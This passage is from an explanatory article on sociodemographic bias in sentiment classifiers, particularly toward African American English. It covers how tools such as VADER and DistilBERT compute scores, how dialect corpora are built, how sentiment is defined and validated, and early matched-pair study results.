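# Sociodemographic bias in sentiment classifiers and the definition of sentiment

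## Sentiment classifiers, African American English and what counts as bias

A sentiment classifier is a program that places a text on a scale from negative to positive. The text's position on the scale is its polarity. The text may be a word, a sentence, a tweet or a whole document. Companies run these programs on customer reviews, and social scientists on millions of posts, to estimate how people feel without reading everything they wrote. The output is usually a label (positive, negative or neutral), a star rating, or a number for the degree of positivity (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*). Some classifiers return named emotions such as anger or joy, and research on bias covers these too.

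A classifier can score a text more negatively because its author wrote it in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many African Americans speak, or because the text names a social group. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training texts, in the people who label those texts, and in associations that a classifier learns between groups and unpleasant words. A more basic possible cause is the procedure that turns "sentiment" into a number, since people mean several things by the word and a single score may blend them.

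### From a sentence to a score

The simplest kind of sentiment classifier looks up each word in a list of scores and adds up the scores. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, built one for social media. They gathered more than 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms, and paid ten online workers to rate each item, without context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4. They dropped items whose average rating was zero or whose ratings varied widely, leaving about 7,500. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

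In the food sentence only "good" has an entry, so the total is 1.9. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version of VADER in a popular Python toolkit, squeeze the total, s, into the range from −1 to 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

For s = 1.9 that comes to 0.44. Hutto and Gilbert set the cut-offs between labels at −0.05 and +0.05, so the sentence counts as positive. Five rules adjust this calculation. Exclamation marks and capitals strengthen a score, while "extremely" raises it and "marginally" lowers it. The word "but" halves the weight of what comes before it and increases the weight of what comes after it by half. A negating word among the three words before a scored word multiplies the score by −0.74, so "The food here isn't good" gets −0.34.

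Hutto and Gilbert designed their word list to record the majority reading of each word, which matters for dialect. Every rater first had to pass a college-level test of English reading. The instructions then asked for the score that "most other people" would choose, because pilot tests had shown that this wording narrowed the spread of answers. A rater who considered a slang term harmless, but knew that others would not, had a reason to give it a lower score, and a 25-cent bonus added to that incentive.

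TextBlob, another widely used tool, returns a polarity from −1 to 1 and a score for how subjective the text is, according to its *Tutorial*. In an example from the publisher O'Reilly, it gives "I love brocoli" [sic] a polarity of 0.5 and "I hate brocoli" a polarity of −0.8. Any method that adds up word scores will miss feeling that no single word expresses. Mohammad's example is "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which clearly expresses frustration but contains no overtly negative word.

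A trained model learns from texts that people have labelled, instead of from a dictionary. A training program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* describes one such model, a general-purpose language model trained further on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model cuts the food sentence into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, combines the numbers across the sentence, and produces probabilities for positive and negative that add up to one. The larger probability decides the label. There is no neutral option, so even "She is a teacher" is labelled positive or negative. The model's accuracy of 91.3 per cent is how often it agrees with the labels on other film-review sentences, and does not measure how well it does on tweets. A user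 also cannot look up why a sentence got its score, as they could with a word list.

With a large language model, a user can skip the training, write an instruction, paste in the text and take the reply as the label. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which tested emotion classifiers on AAE tweets, includes such a prompt. It lists seven emotions with near-synonyms (anger includes irritability, rage, envy and annoyance, among others), asks for the emotions "intended by the author" with an intensity from 1 to 3, and specifies the answer format. Given the food sentence, a model might return joy at intensity 2. The prompt's wording and any worked examples define the task, and these can be inconsistent. In one of the paper's worked examples, the explanation of a scornful tweet rules out sadness and notes an undercurrent of anger, but the answer given is disgust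 and sadness.

### The grammar of African American English

AAE has rules that its speakers follow, and they notice when someone breaks them. The Linguistic Society of America called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). Most studies compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in schools and national news.

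Habitual "be" is one rule that outsiders miss. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. In her *Survey chapter* on AAE for APiCS Online, the linguist Lisa Green notes that speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but reject the same sentence about one particular pool. A pool stays in one place, so its being there cannot recur. Completive "done" marks a finished event, so "Bruce done left" means that Bruce has already left. Negative concord marks one negation on several words, so "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the linking verb "to be". In *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, Green gives "She a teacher" for "She is a teacher", but the verb remains in "I'm happy".

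Some of these features also occur outside AAE. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon resource, describes negative concord as common to many vernacular dialects of American English, whereas linguists think "ain't" for "didn't" is unique to AAE.

The effect of each feature depends on the kind of classifier. A missing "is" makes no difference to VADER, which has no score for the word, but a trained model processes the whole sentence, so the omission can affect its output. VADER does misread negative concord. In "The food here ain't never good", the code by Hutto and colleagues multiplies the score for "good", 1.9, by −0.74 once for each negator. The sentence ends up with a score of +0.26, so a complaint is labelled positive. "The food here isn't ever good" gets −0.34. AAE can also express disapproval through grammar. Green translates the start of "Sue come telling me that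 I be giving out too much information" as "Sue had the audacity to tell me". The word "come" expresses the indignation, but no ordinary sentiment list would mark it as negative. So a classifier that handles AAE badly need not always err towards the negative.

The word "ass", by contrast, can lower a sentence's score. Dorn and colleagues describe two uses. In "I divorced his ass", it combines with "his" as a kind of pronoun, and the sentence means "I divorced him". In "some random-ass bar", it is an intensifier. Bengtson (2021), in *Post-Intensifying*, glosses "a grown-ass man" as something like "a very grown man". Speakers of other American dialects use these forms too. A word list has one entry for the word, however it is used. A copy of the AFINN list that Apache hosts scores "ass" at −4 and "awesome" at +4. On that list, "I divorced his ass" scores four points lower than "I divorced him".

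Spelling and spacing also affect the score. VADER splits text at spaces, so it treats "random-ass" as one unknown word that adds nothing, but it scores the "ass" in "his ass" separately. Its programmers wrote a table of seven exceptions, which sets "bad ass" at +1.5 but does not include "his ass".

### How researchers find AAE text

Tweets are not labeled by dialect, so researchers have to infer it. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) did this using location and census data, and much of the later work builds on their TwitterAAE corpus. They took public tweets from 2013 that included coordinates and looked up the census blockgroup, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, from which each was sent. Removing retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they then calculated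 the average shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from.

Blodgett and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that sorts words into four categories, one for each group. The share of a tweet that belongs to category k depends on its words and on the neighbourhood together:

(n_k + α·π_k) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of words in the tweet, n_k is the number assigned to the category so far, π_k is the census share, and α is a constant that the researchers set to 10. Tweets in their samples averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood's census share counts about as much as the words in a typical tweet. For each word, the model multiplies the formula's result by how typical the word is of the category, and it repeats the sorting until the results settle.

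The corpus consists of all tweets by users whose language fell at least 80 per cent into the African American category (830,000 tweets), plus a white-aligned set of 7.3 million built the same way. Blodgett and colleagues checked both sets for known features of AAE. Habitual "be" was about twelve times as frequent in the first set as in the second, and 30 of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", were also more common there. The categories are still imprecise. The "Asian" category included all kinds of foreign-language words and barely matched where Asian residents lived.

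Dorn and colleagues counted dialect features instead. Their software searches a tweet for about fifteen features, including habitual "be", "ain't", completive "done" and absent copula, scores each from 0 to 1 and averages the scores to get what they call dialect density. Tweets at 0.07 or above form the high-AAE group. With fifteen features, one at full strength contributes 0.067, so a tweet needs only one strong feature and a trace of another to qualify. The score rises with the Black share of the author's neighbourhood (a correlation of 0.68). But the features also include "ass" and the n-word. Including them is linguistically defensible because both have distinctive uses in AAE, but many classifiers treat them as negative. A tweet can therefore enter the high-AAE group partly because of these words, so differences between high-density and low-density tweets may partly reflect the amount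 of profanity.

Neither method identifies anyone's race. Many African Americans do not speak AAE or use it only with certain people, and some of its speakers are not African American. Dorn and colleagues, for example, mention queer communities that have adopted its features. A census figure describes a place, and Blodgett and colleagues call theirs a "rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics. A Black writer who tweets in SAE may well be placed in the comparison group. Results from either method therefore apply to a way of writing, and to Black writers only to the extent that they use it.

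### Bias by authorship and bias by mention

Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*, describe sociodemographic bias as a difference in how a model performs across social groups. This covers two situations that are easily confused. Bias by authorship disadvantages the people who write the text, as when a classifier scores "She a teacher" below "She is a teacher", though both mean the same thing. Bias by mention disadvantages the people the text is about, whoever wrote it. Hugging Face warns of this second kind in its film-review model, where the probability of a positive label for "This film was filmed in [country]" changes radically with the country.

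Researchers can test for either kind of bias with matched pairs, two texts meant to say the same thing. They vary the dialect to test for authorship bias, and a name or another identity term (a word that signals a group, such as "blind" or "gay") to test for mention bias. Passing one test is no evidence of passing the other, since a classifier could treat every country name alike and still misclassify a sentence because it omits the copula. Real posts can combine dialect and identity terms, as when someone uses the n-word in its reclaimed sense in an AAE tweet about a friend.

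### Three ways to state a gap

Studies of either bias report one of three differences between groups. A reference label, usually a human judgement, is the label that researchers treat as correct when they count a classifier's errors.

| Gap | What researchers subtract | Reference labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | The average score of one group's texts from that of the other's | No |
| Label rate | The share labelled, say, negative in one group from the share in the other | No |
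| Error rate | The share labelled wrongly in one group from the share in the other | Yes |

The three can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. VADER labels a tweet that scores 0.04 neutral and one that scores 0.06 positive, though the scores hardly differ. The scores for "The food here is good" and "The food here is great" differ by 0.18, but VADER labels both sentences positive.

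Without reference labels, a lower average score for AAE tweets than for SAE tweets could mean that the classifier is biased or that the AAE tweets in the sample really are unhappier. Matched pairs avoid this problem if the two versions have the same meaning and tone, because their scores should then agree whatever the correct score is.

The most commonly discussed error rate is the false positive rate, which is the share of texts without a given property, such as anger, that the classifier labels as having it. Suppose annotators find no anger in 60 of 100 AAE tweets and 80 of 100 SAE tweets, and the classifier labels 15 of the 60 and 8 of the 80 as angry. The false positive rates are then 25 and 10 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of angry tweets that the classifier misses. Some researchers divide the two groups' rates instead of subtracting them, but a ratio of two can mean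 rates of 1 and 2 per cent or of 30 and 60 per cent.

All of this assumes that the annotators correctly identified which tweets are angry. If they labeled tweets in African American English as angry when the writers were not, a classifier that makes the same mistake counts as correct, and the measured gap shrinks.

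## How sentiment is defined, and how a definition can create or hide a gap

An annotator's label for a tweet can be right or wrong only if there is a shared understanding of what the annotator was looking for. Someone told to label "sentiment" might look for the writer's mood, the writer's opinion of something, or unpleasant words. In most film reviews, all three agree. In "I divorced his ass", they may not. The sentence contains a rude word and the writer probably has a low opinion of the man, but she may be delighted, so a single label cannot record all three.

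### What researchers mean by the word

In *The Sentiment Problem*, Venkit, Srinath and colleagues (2023) reviewed research papers for definitions of sentiment. They searched the main archive of language-processing research, the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and two general databases, and followed references from paper to paper. They started with 256 papers and kept 189, according to an interview in AIhub's *A critical survey towards deconstructing sentiment analysis* (2023). Sixty of the 189 apply sentiment analysis to practical questions, most often in health and medicine. Another 43 present a model and 19 present a dataset. The rest are surveys, theoretical frameworks and other work. At least three people checked how each paper was coded.

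Of the 60 application papers, 31 explain the framework they use, meaning the principles that guide the measurement, and two define sentiment. Of the 62 papers on models and datasets, 18 describe a framework and two try to define sentiment. In total, four of the 122 papers, or about 3 per cent, offer a definition. The sample is not random, since Venkit and colleagues deliberately chose well-cited models, but if anything this makes the result worse, because these are the tools that other people use. The count covers only what the papers state, and a team could have given its annotators careful instructions without publishing them.

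The models and datasets also use 11 different metrics, all of which count as sentiment analysis. Some classify text as positive or negative, some as subjective or objective, and some return a number between −1 and +1. Others use different lists of emotions. One list has six basic emotions, such as joy and disgust, while another has eleven states, including fatigue, serenity and shyness.

"Sentiment" had a narrower meaning at first. Venkit and colleagues trace the phrase to work from 2001 on stock-market message boards. Product reviews soon became the main material because they were plentiful, and a well-known 2002 paper defined sentiment as the "overall opinion towards the subject matter". In 2005, a researcher who used emoticons as labels described it as the author's "general feeling" towards the subject. Another team, which trained a classifier on tweets in 2009, defined it as "a personal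 positive or negative feeling or opinion". VADER's makers broadened it further in 2014 by defining sentiment analysis to cover opinions, sentiments, evaluations, attitudes and emotions.

Sentiment methods moved from reviews to tweets, where a writer's feelings, opinions and word choice are less likely to match. A review has one subject and a writer who wants readers to know the verdict, while a tweet may have no subject and may be meant for a few friends who already know the context. Both the older and newer senses of sentiment are still in use. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of related concepts, gives a broad sense, in which sentiment is any expression of a perspective, and a narrow one, in which it is only the positive, neutral or negative direction of an opinion.

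### Constructs and their stand-ins

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social scientists' vocabulary for this problem to the study of bias in computer systems. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or sentiment. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into a label or number. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on biased systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

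Many American hospitals used software that predicted patients' future costs to find those who most needed extra help. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. In one system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for help were Black. Even perfect cost predictions could have produced this result, because the gap came from the choice to predict costs instead of need.

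Many classifiers define sentiment coarsely, combining the writer's feeling, their opinion of something, their tone and any rude words into one polarity score. A word list can accurately record how most raters react to "ass" and still lower the scores of African American English sentences that contain the word but express no hostility.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to check an operationalisation, which they group under construct validity. Content validity requires the procedure to capture everything relevant to the construct and nothing else, so a score for feeling that changes with profanity fails by including something irrelevant. Discriminant validity requires that the score not track anything unrelated to the construct, so a score that changes with dialect across a matched pair in AAE and SAE fails. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct,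 but it can mislead when those measures share a flaw. Two crime-risk scores that both use arrests as a stand-in for crime would agree with each other, as Jacobs and Wallach point out. Two word lists that both count "ass" as hostile would also agree.

Reliability is a separate property from those above. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and VADER is perfectly reliable in this sense because it always gives a sentence the same score.

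Checks of this kind are not yet routine. In *ValiTex*, Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) recommend that researchers explain the concept, and how it should appear in the text, before measuring it. In their earlier review of work that measures social concepts from text, they found that researchers stated the type of evidence supplied for only 9 per cent of the validation steps reported.

### Whose sentiment

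A classifier can try to identify the feeling of the writer, the reader or someone else the text mentions. Mohammad notes that when a writer reports a bad event without comment, developers must also decide whether to treat the writer's sentiment as neutral or as negative.

The invented AAE tweet "They done closed the clinic" is negative if the event decides the label, but neutral if the label requires an overt sign of the writer's own feeling. The second rule depends on readers recognizing such signs, even though it looks more cautious. A reader who does not know that "come" expresses indignation in Green's "Sue come telling me" would find no sign of feeling there. Applying the rule would then hide anger that AAE speakers had expressed plainly.

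One practical reason to ask for the reader's reaction is that annotators may agree on it more often, as they did in earlier work cited by *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) that compared readers' emotions with writers'. *EmoBank* (2022) labels the writer's and the reader's emotions separately for the same sentences. But defining sentiment as the reader's reaction can hide a gap between dialects. Suppose that most readers in the sample speak SAE and find an affectionate AAE tweet off-putting. Under this definition, "negative" is the correct label, and a study of error rates can report no gap without any annotator having made a mistake.

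If sentiment means what the writer felt, the writer is the obvious person to label it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they had expressed in each. Other people then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models that Li and colleagues tried fell within the same range. Most datasets lack these first-party labels and have only outsiders' labels, so a classifier with high accuracy may be good at predicting outsiders' judgments rather than writers' feelings.

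*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* separates sentiment from stance, an author's position towards a particular target. Political scientists have found that in tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, supporters and opponents both wrote mostly in negative language, and a tweet's tone was almost no help in telling which side its author was on. Someone who supports a protest against a police shooting and writes angrily about the shooting in AAE would get a negative score. An analyst who read that score as opposition to the protest would mistake a supporter for an opponent, and improving the classifier's accuracy on AAE would not fix the error.

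### Where the labels come from

Star ratings are cheap to collect, and they have an advantage for dialect research because the writer supplies them, so no outsider can misread the text. But a rating sums up a whole experience, and the text may focus on only part of it. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026), a study of visitor reviews, found that rating and text disagreed in 18.6 per cent of cases. The mismatches followed patterns, with some reviewers giving lower ratings than their words suggested and others giving five stars, apparently out of obligation. If such habits differ between communities, a model trained on star ratings will learn the difference as if it were a difference in sentiment. Such a difference between communities can't be assumed, but it is hard to rule out using only ratings and text.

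Emoji and emoticons allow a similar shortcut. *The emojification of sentiment on social media* (2021) gives the example "I've enjoyed watching the show today :)". The researcher deletes the smile, keeps the words and labels them positive. These labels are rough. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes an automatic method that used emoji to label 60 per cent of a set of English tweets and word lists to label the rest. About 66 per cent of the labels were right, so annotators would have had to correct the remaining third. For AAE, the risk is that some emoji mean different things to different groups. If one community uses a crying face for laughter, its jokes will be labelled negative in the training data.

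Paid annotators are the third common source, and VADER's word list shows one way their views can disappear. Its makers dropped words whose ratings varied widely, and the documentation for a packaged version of VADER gives the limit as a standard deviation of 2.5. That rule cannot remove a word that nine outsiders rate as negative and one annotator from the community that uses it considers harmless. Nine ratings of −2 and one of 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the word enters the list with a score of −1.8.

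### The label set and the unit

Many classifiers offer a neutral label, and people use it for different things. *DynaSent* (2020), a sentiment benchmark, notes that a three-star review can be indifferent, mixed or undecided. It also relabelled part of a standard set of film-review sentences using its own process, with five annotators per sentence. The old and new labels matched closely for positive and negative sentences, but many of the old neutral sentences were relabelled as mixed or had no majority label.

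Removing the neutral label makes a classifier look better. *IndoBERT-Sentiment* (2026), a model for Indonesian, reached 88.1 per cent accuracy with three labels and 96.06 per cent with two. The second version did not have to deal with neutral texts at all, because its makers took them out of the data. In real use such texts still arrive, and a two-label classifier must call each one positive or negative. If it tends to give AAE slightly lower scores, mild AAE messages will come out negative where their SAE counterparts come out positive. With a neutral label, the same messages might simply collect in the middle. (A later section describes real data in which changing the label set changes the result.)

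The unit of text also affects the score, as VADER's formula shows. Suppose an AAE writer's post has five sentences, each containing one word that the list scores at −1. Scored separately, each sentence gets −1/√(1 + 15), or −0.25, so the average is also −0.25. Scored as one text, the post has a total of −5 and gets −5/√(25 + 15), or −0.79. A word list that is a little unfair to a dialect therefore looks much more unfair on long texts, unless the user first splits them into sentences, as a demonstration included with VADER does.

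### Where to put the cut-off

When scores run from −1 to +1, someone also has to choose the cut-offs for neutral. VADER's *About the Scoring* gives typical cut-offs of −0.5 and +0.5, while the documentation for the packaged version gives −0.05 and +0.05, as in the original paper. The wording is otherwise nearly identical, so the larger numbers may be a slip. Anyone who uses them will label both "The food here is good" (0.44) and "The food here isn't good" (−0.34) as neutral.

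Cut-offs can affect a comparison between dialects, as two invented messages illustrate. Each message has an SAE and an AAE version with the same meaning and tone.

| | SAE score | AAE score | Labels with a cut at zero | Labels with a neutral band from −0.2 to +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | +0.10 | −0.10 | Positive, negative | Neutral, neutral |
| Message B | +0.25 | +0.05 | Positive, positive | Positive, neutral |

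The AAE version scores 0.20 lower in both cases. A cut at zero gives the two versions of message A opposite labels, while a neutral band gives them the same label. For message B, the labels match under the cut at zero but differ under the neutral band, so adding a neutral label does not always remove the gap.

The same reasoning works for a whole dataset. Suppose that every AAE version scores exactly 0.20 below its SAE version, and that a text is negative if it scores below some cut-off c. An AAE version is then negative whenever its SAE version scores below c + 0.20. The extra negative labels all come from messages in a narrow strip:

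gap in negative labels = share of messages with SAE scores from c to c + 0.20

Suppose a classifier scores the AAE version of every message 0.20 lower than the SAE version. Of 1,000 messages, 300 have SAE scores between 0 and 0.20, and 50 between −0.20 and 0. If scores below zero count as negative, the AAE versions get 300 more negative labels, a gap of 30 percentage points. If only scores below −0.20 count, they get 50 more, a gap of 5 points, even though the classifier treats AAE the same way in both cases. Two studies with the same classifier and the same cut-off can also report very different gaps because one happened to use milder messages.

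The choice of cut-off does not always matter. *SentiWords* (2015), which tested word lists, tried cut-offs of ±0.5 and ±0.2 on one collection of sentences and got consistent results. But it tested overall accuracy, not a difference between groups, which depends on the few texts near the cut-off. One solution is to compare how scores are spread in different groups without fixing a cut-off. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents measures that do this.

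A cut-off only determines how much of the 0.20 difference appears in the labels. It cannot explain why the classifier scored the AAE version lower. A definition could explain that only if it had shaped the word list, the training labels or the prompt.

### Does the definition cause the bias?

Venkit and colleagues argue that sociodemographic bias comes partly from a lack of nuance in measuring sentiment, but they don't test this with an experiment on definitions. They count how many papers define sentiment, cite earlier studies that found bias, and run five short sentences through TextBlob to show that some identity terms lower the score. The TextBlob test changes the person described but keeps the definition the same, so it can detect bias by mention but can't identify its cause. They also don't compare classifiers whose makers defined sentiment with those whose makers did not, which would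 be hard with so few definitions available. In the same passage, they give a separate explanation for the bias, which is that training data fail to represent everyone's perspective.

There are at least three such rivals.

**Sparse dialect data.** A model trained on little AAE will handle it badly under any definition. This would explain a higher error rate, but not obviously why the errors lean negative. They could as easily be wrongly positive, as VADER's is with "ain't never good". If scarcity is the main cause, adding AAE texts labelled under the old instructions should shrink the gap.

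Outsiders may misread what AAE writers mean even when the instructions are clear. Dorn and colleagues found that in-group annotators generally marked more emotion in tweets than outsiders did, except that outsiders saw more disgust in tweets with many AAE features. Li and colleagues found that annotators who shared a writer's age group, gender and race matched the writer's own labels better than annotators who differed on at least two of these. The advantage was statistically reliable but small, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.32 and 0.28. The study did not look at dialect, so these figures may understate the problem for AAE, but they suggest that recruiting insiders will not by itself produce the writer's view. If misreading is the main cause of the gap, changing the annotators while keeping the same instructions should change the gap.

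A language model may have learned to associate a group, or its way of writing, with unpleasant words before anyone trained it on sentiment. Better labels might then correct only part of the bias, and a user who only prompts the model supplies no training labels to improve.

The definition could also work through these causes. An annotator with vague instructions presumably relies more on impressions, which makes misreading more likely. But there is some evidence against this from a related task. A 2017 study found that giving annotators a definition of hate speech did not make them agree more.

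To isolate the effect of a definition, an experiment has to change only the definition. Two studies from 2026 do this for concepts other than sentiment. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, protest and hate speech. Because any change of wording can affect a model, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules. Switching definitions changed between 2.9 and 61.0 per cent of the labels, depending on concept and model, and rewording changed between 1.4 and 22.2 per cent. Switching always had a larger effect than rewording, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. The 61 per cent is not very informative, since it comes from fake-news claims too short to contain the facts that some definitions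 require. Labels for hate speech, probably the closest of the six concepts to sentiment, changed least.

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, ran a similar experiment on people as well as models. They randomly assigned 354 Americans different definitions of four kinds of media bias and asked them to rate news articles from 1 to 6. For biased language, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Making a definition longer without changing its concept had little or no effect. The concept seems to matter more than how fully the definition explains it, which differs slightly from Venkit and colleagues' complaint about vagueness.

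The choice of concept had a modest effect on people's ratings. Even for biased language, it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and people given the same definition often disagreed. The choice affected the four language models more, with differences roughly 1.3 to 4 times as large in most comparisons. The definition in a prompt may therefore matter more now that models do so much of the labelling.

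*Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) had annotators label only the sentiment towards a target and ignore whether the news was good or bad. Agreement rose to as much as 60 per cent. The study did not compare dialects, though, and higher agreement does not show that the labels were fair.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the definition of sentiment and then measured the gap between AAE and SAE. Other studies show that definitions change labels, but the gap would stay the same if a new definition lowered the scores of AAE and SAE texts equally. Such an experiment would need matched pairs of AAE and SAE texts, annotators or a model assigned at random to different definitions (such as the writer's feeling or how polite the text sounds), and a reworded version of each definition as a control. If the AAE versions scored 0.20 lower than the SAE versions under "politeness" and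 0.05 lower under "the writer's feeling", and rewording made no difference, the change of definition would account for 0.15 of the gap, and the remaining 0.05 would need another explanation.

### Finer labels and what disagreement looks like

Replacing the single scale with more specific labels may not avoid the problem, since the disgust that outsiders saw in AAE tweets is already a specific label. Finer categories give annotators more ways to apply a stereotype, but they also make the stereotype easier to notice. If an in-group annotator marks a tweet as angry and an outsider marks it as disgusted, their disagreement is visible in the labels. Merging both labels into "negative" hides it.

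It is harder to say whether the disagreement is about the writer at all. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined individual annotators' choices instead of the final labels. For some of the data, three people labelled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three emotions each. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42 per cent of passages, but shared at least one emotion in 62 per cent. Their differences were not random. When one chose anger, the other was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. In a much larger set of online comments, some annotators habitually combined neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance, that others kept apart.

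An outsider who sees disgust in an AAE tweet may thus have misjudged the writer, or may just draw the line between anger and disgust in a different place. Comparing the same annotators' labels for SAE tweets could help to separate these explanations. An annotator who just draws the line differently would prefer "disgust" in both dialects, so a preference for it only in AAE points to a problem with how they read the dialect.

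Missing answers can also look like disagreement. The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 passages. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) first counted the blanks as "no emotion", and the third annotator's agreement with one of the others was only 0.08 (F1). On the passages the third annotator had labelled, it was 0.39. Part of the difference may be that those passages were easier, since the other two annotators also agreed more on them. But if outsiders skip AAE tweets they cannot follow, and the dataset records each blank as "no emotion", a classifier will learn that those tweets are unemotional.

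Most datasets settle such differences by majority vote. If two outsiders and one in-group annotator label each tweet, the outsiders decide the label whenever they agree. Publishing the share of votes for each label is better, but Öhman and colleagues show that it still loses information, because the same shares can arise when one person sees two emotions in a text or when two people read it differently. Researchers need to know who chose each label before they can tell whether people who know a dialect read it differently from people who don't.

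## The same message in two dialects

Matched pairs supply much of the evidence on bias by authorship, because a change of dialect alone should not change a score, however the classifier's makers define sentiment. Comparing AAE posts with unrelated SAE posts takes less work and is still common, but the results are much harder to interpret.

### Unmatched posts

Suppose a researcher scores a pile of AAE posts and a pile of SAE posts and compares the averages. Let m be the average feeling that the writers in a pile expressed, and e the classifier's average error on that pile. Then:

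gap in scores = (m_AAE − m_SAE) + (e_AAE − e_SAE)

The researcher sees only the combined effect of the writers' mood and the classifier's bias. If the AAE posts score 0.10 lower, their writers may even have been happier by 0.05 while the classifier lowered their scores by 0.15. Collecting more posts won't separate the two effects; it only makes the estimate of their total more precise.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, faced this problem when testing VADER, TextBlob and Flair, a trained sentiment model. They compared 250 AAE tweets with 250 mainstream ones from the TwitterAAE corpus, and they acknowledge that they did not control for controversial topics. Their interviews are no better matched, since the Black speakers were born between 1891 and 2005 and came from several cities, while the white speakers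 were about 40 middle-class people from central Ohio. A third set, YouTube reviews of acclaimed films, varies less in subject, but the reviewers could still like or dislike the films.

The researchers tried to correct for such differences statistically. They counted the AAE expressions in each text, using a dictionary of more than 1,800 entries, and tested whether the count predicted the sentiment score after controlling for parts of speech and categories of words such as swearing and negation. Tweets with more AAE expressions had more negative VADER scores, but the count had no reliable effect on TextBlob or Flair scores. In the interviews, only Flair's scores were affected.

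These controls are weak for AAE because their word categories come from LIWC, a program that is itself a set of word lists. If LIWC counts "ass" as swearing, then holding swearing constant removes part of the gap the study is meant to measure. The dictionary of "AAE expressions" is also a poor marker of dialect. Mainstream tweets contained 1.04 of these expressions on average, and AAE tweets contained 1.49. The white Ohioans also used more of them per interview than the Black speakers did.

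Resende and colleagues also searched their data for sentences with similar meanings and very different scores. They paired the highest-scoring 2.5 per cent of sentences with the lowest-scoring 2.5 per cent and kept the pairs that a language model rated as similar. The search found no usable pairs on Twitter, but it kept 243 of 592,606 pairs from the interviews. In 77 per cent of these 243, the sentence with the worse score contained more AAE expressions, and in 12 per cent it contained fewer. These figures pool sentiment classifiers with programs that detect toxic language. But a search that starts from opposite extremes tends to find sentences that really do differ in feeling. For example, "I loved that film" and "I hated that film" are about the same thing, so a similarity measure can easily rate them as close.

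The unmatched design is still used despite these difficulties. In *NLP Bias and African American English*, Roy and Javed (2025) set out to compare AAE and SAE tweets from the same corpus, using newer language models as well as VADER.

Both versions in a matched pair express the same feeling, which removes the first bracket of the formula, so the writer's mood cannot explain a difference in scores. Resende and colleagues give a few handmade examples. Flair scores "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The score falls to −0.73 when the n-word replaces "friends" and two words are respelled as "neva" and "ina". VADER and TextBlob score neither version as negative. One pair proves little about a classifier in general.

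### The last five words of 2,019 tweets

For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to rewrite 2,019 tweets from TwitterAAE in SAE. Several later studies reuse the resulting pairs. The team mainly wanted to study how GPT-2, an early language model, continues a text in each dialect, so they cut off the last five words of every tweet, gave GPT-2 the rest, and compared its continuation with the real ending. The sentiment classifier scored only the endings, about a quarter of an average tweet, so dialect words that came earlier, such as "ain't", were not in the text it scored.

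They used the DistilBERT film-review model, which has no neutral label, and an average of VADER and TextBlob, which allows one.

| Real endings | SAE | AAE | AAE minus SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT: negative | 49.88% | 57.65% | +7.77 points |
| DistilBERT: mean score | 0.0066 | −0.1436 | −0.1502 |
| VADER and TextBlob: negative | 20.28% | 19.71% | −0.57 points |
| VADER and TextBlob: neutral | 55.05% | 55.23% | +0.18 points |
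| VADER and TextBlob: positive | 24.67% | 25.06% | +0.39 points |
| VADER and TextBlob: mean score | 0.0779 | 0.0325 | −0.0454 |

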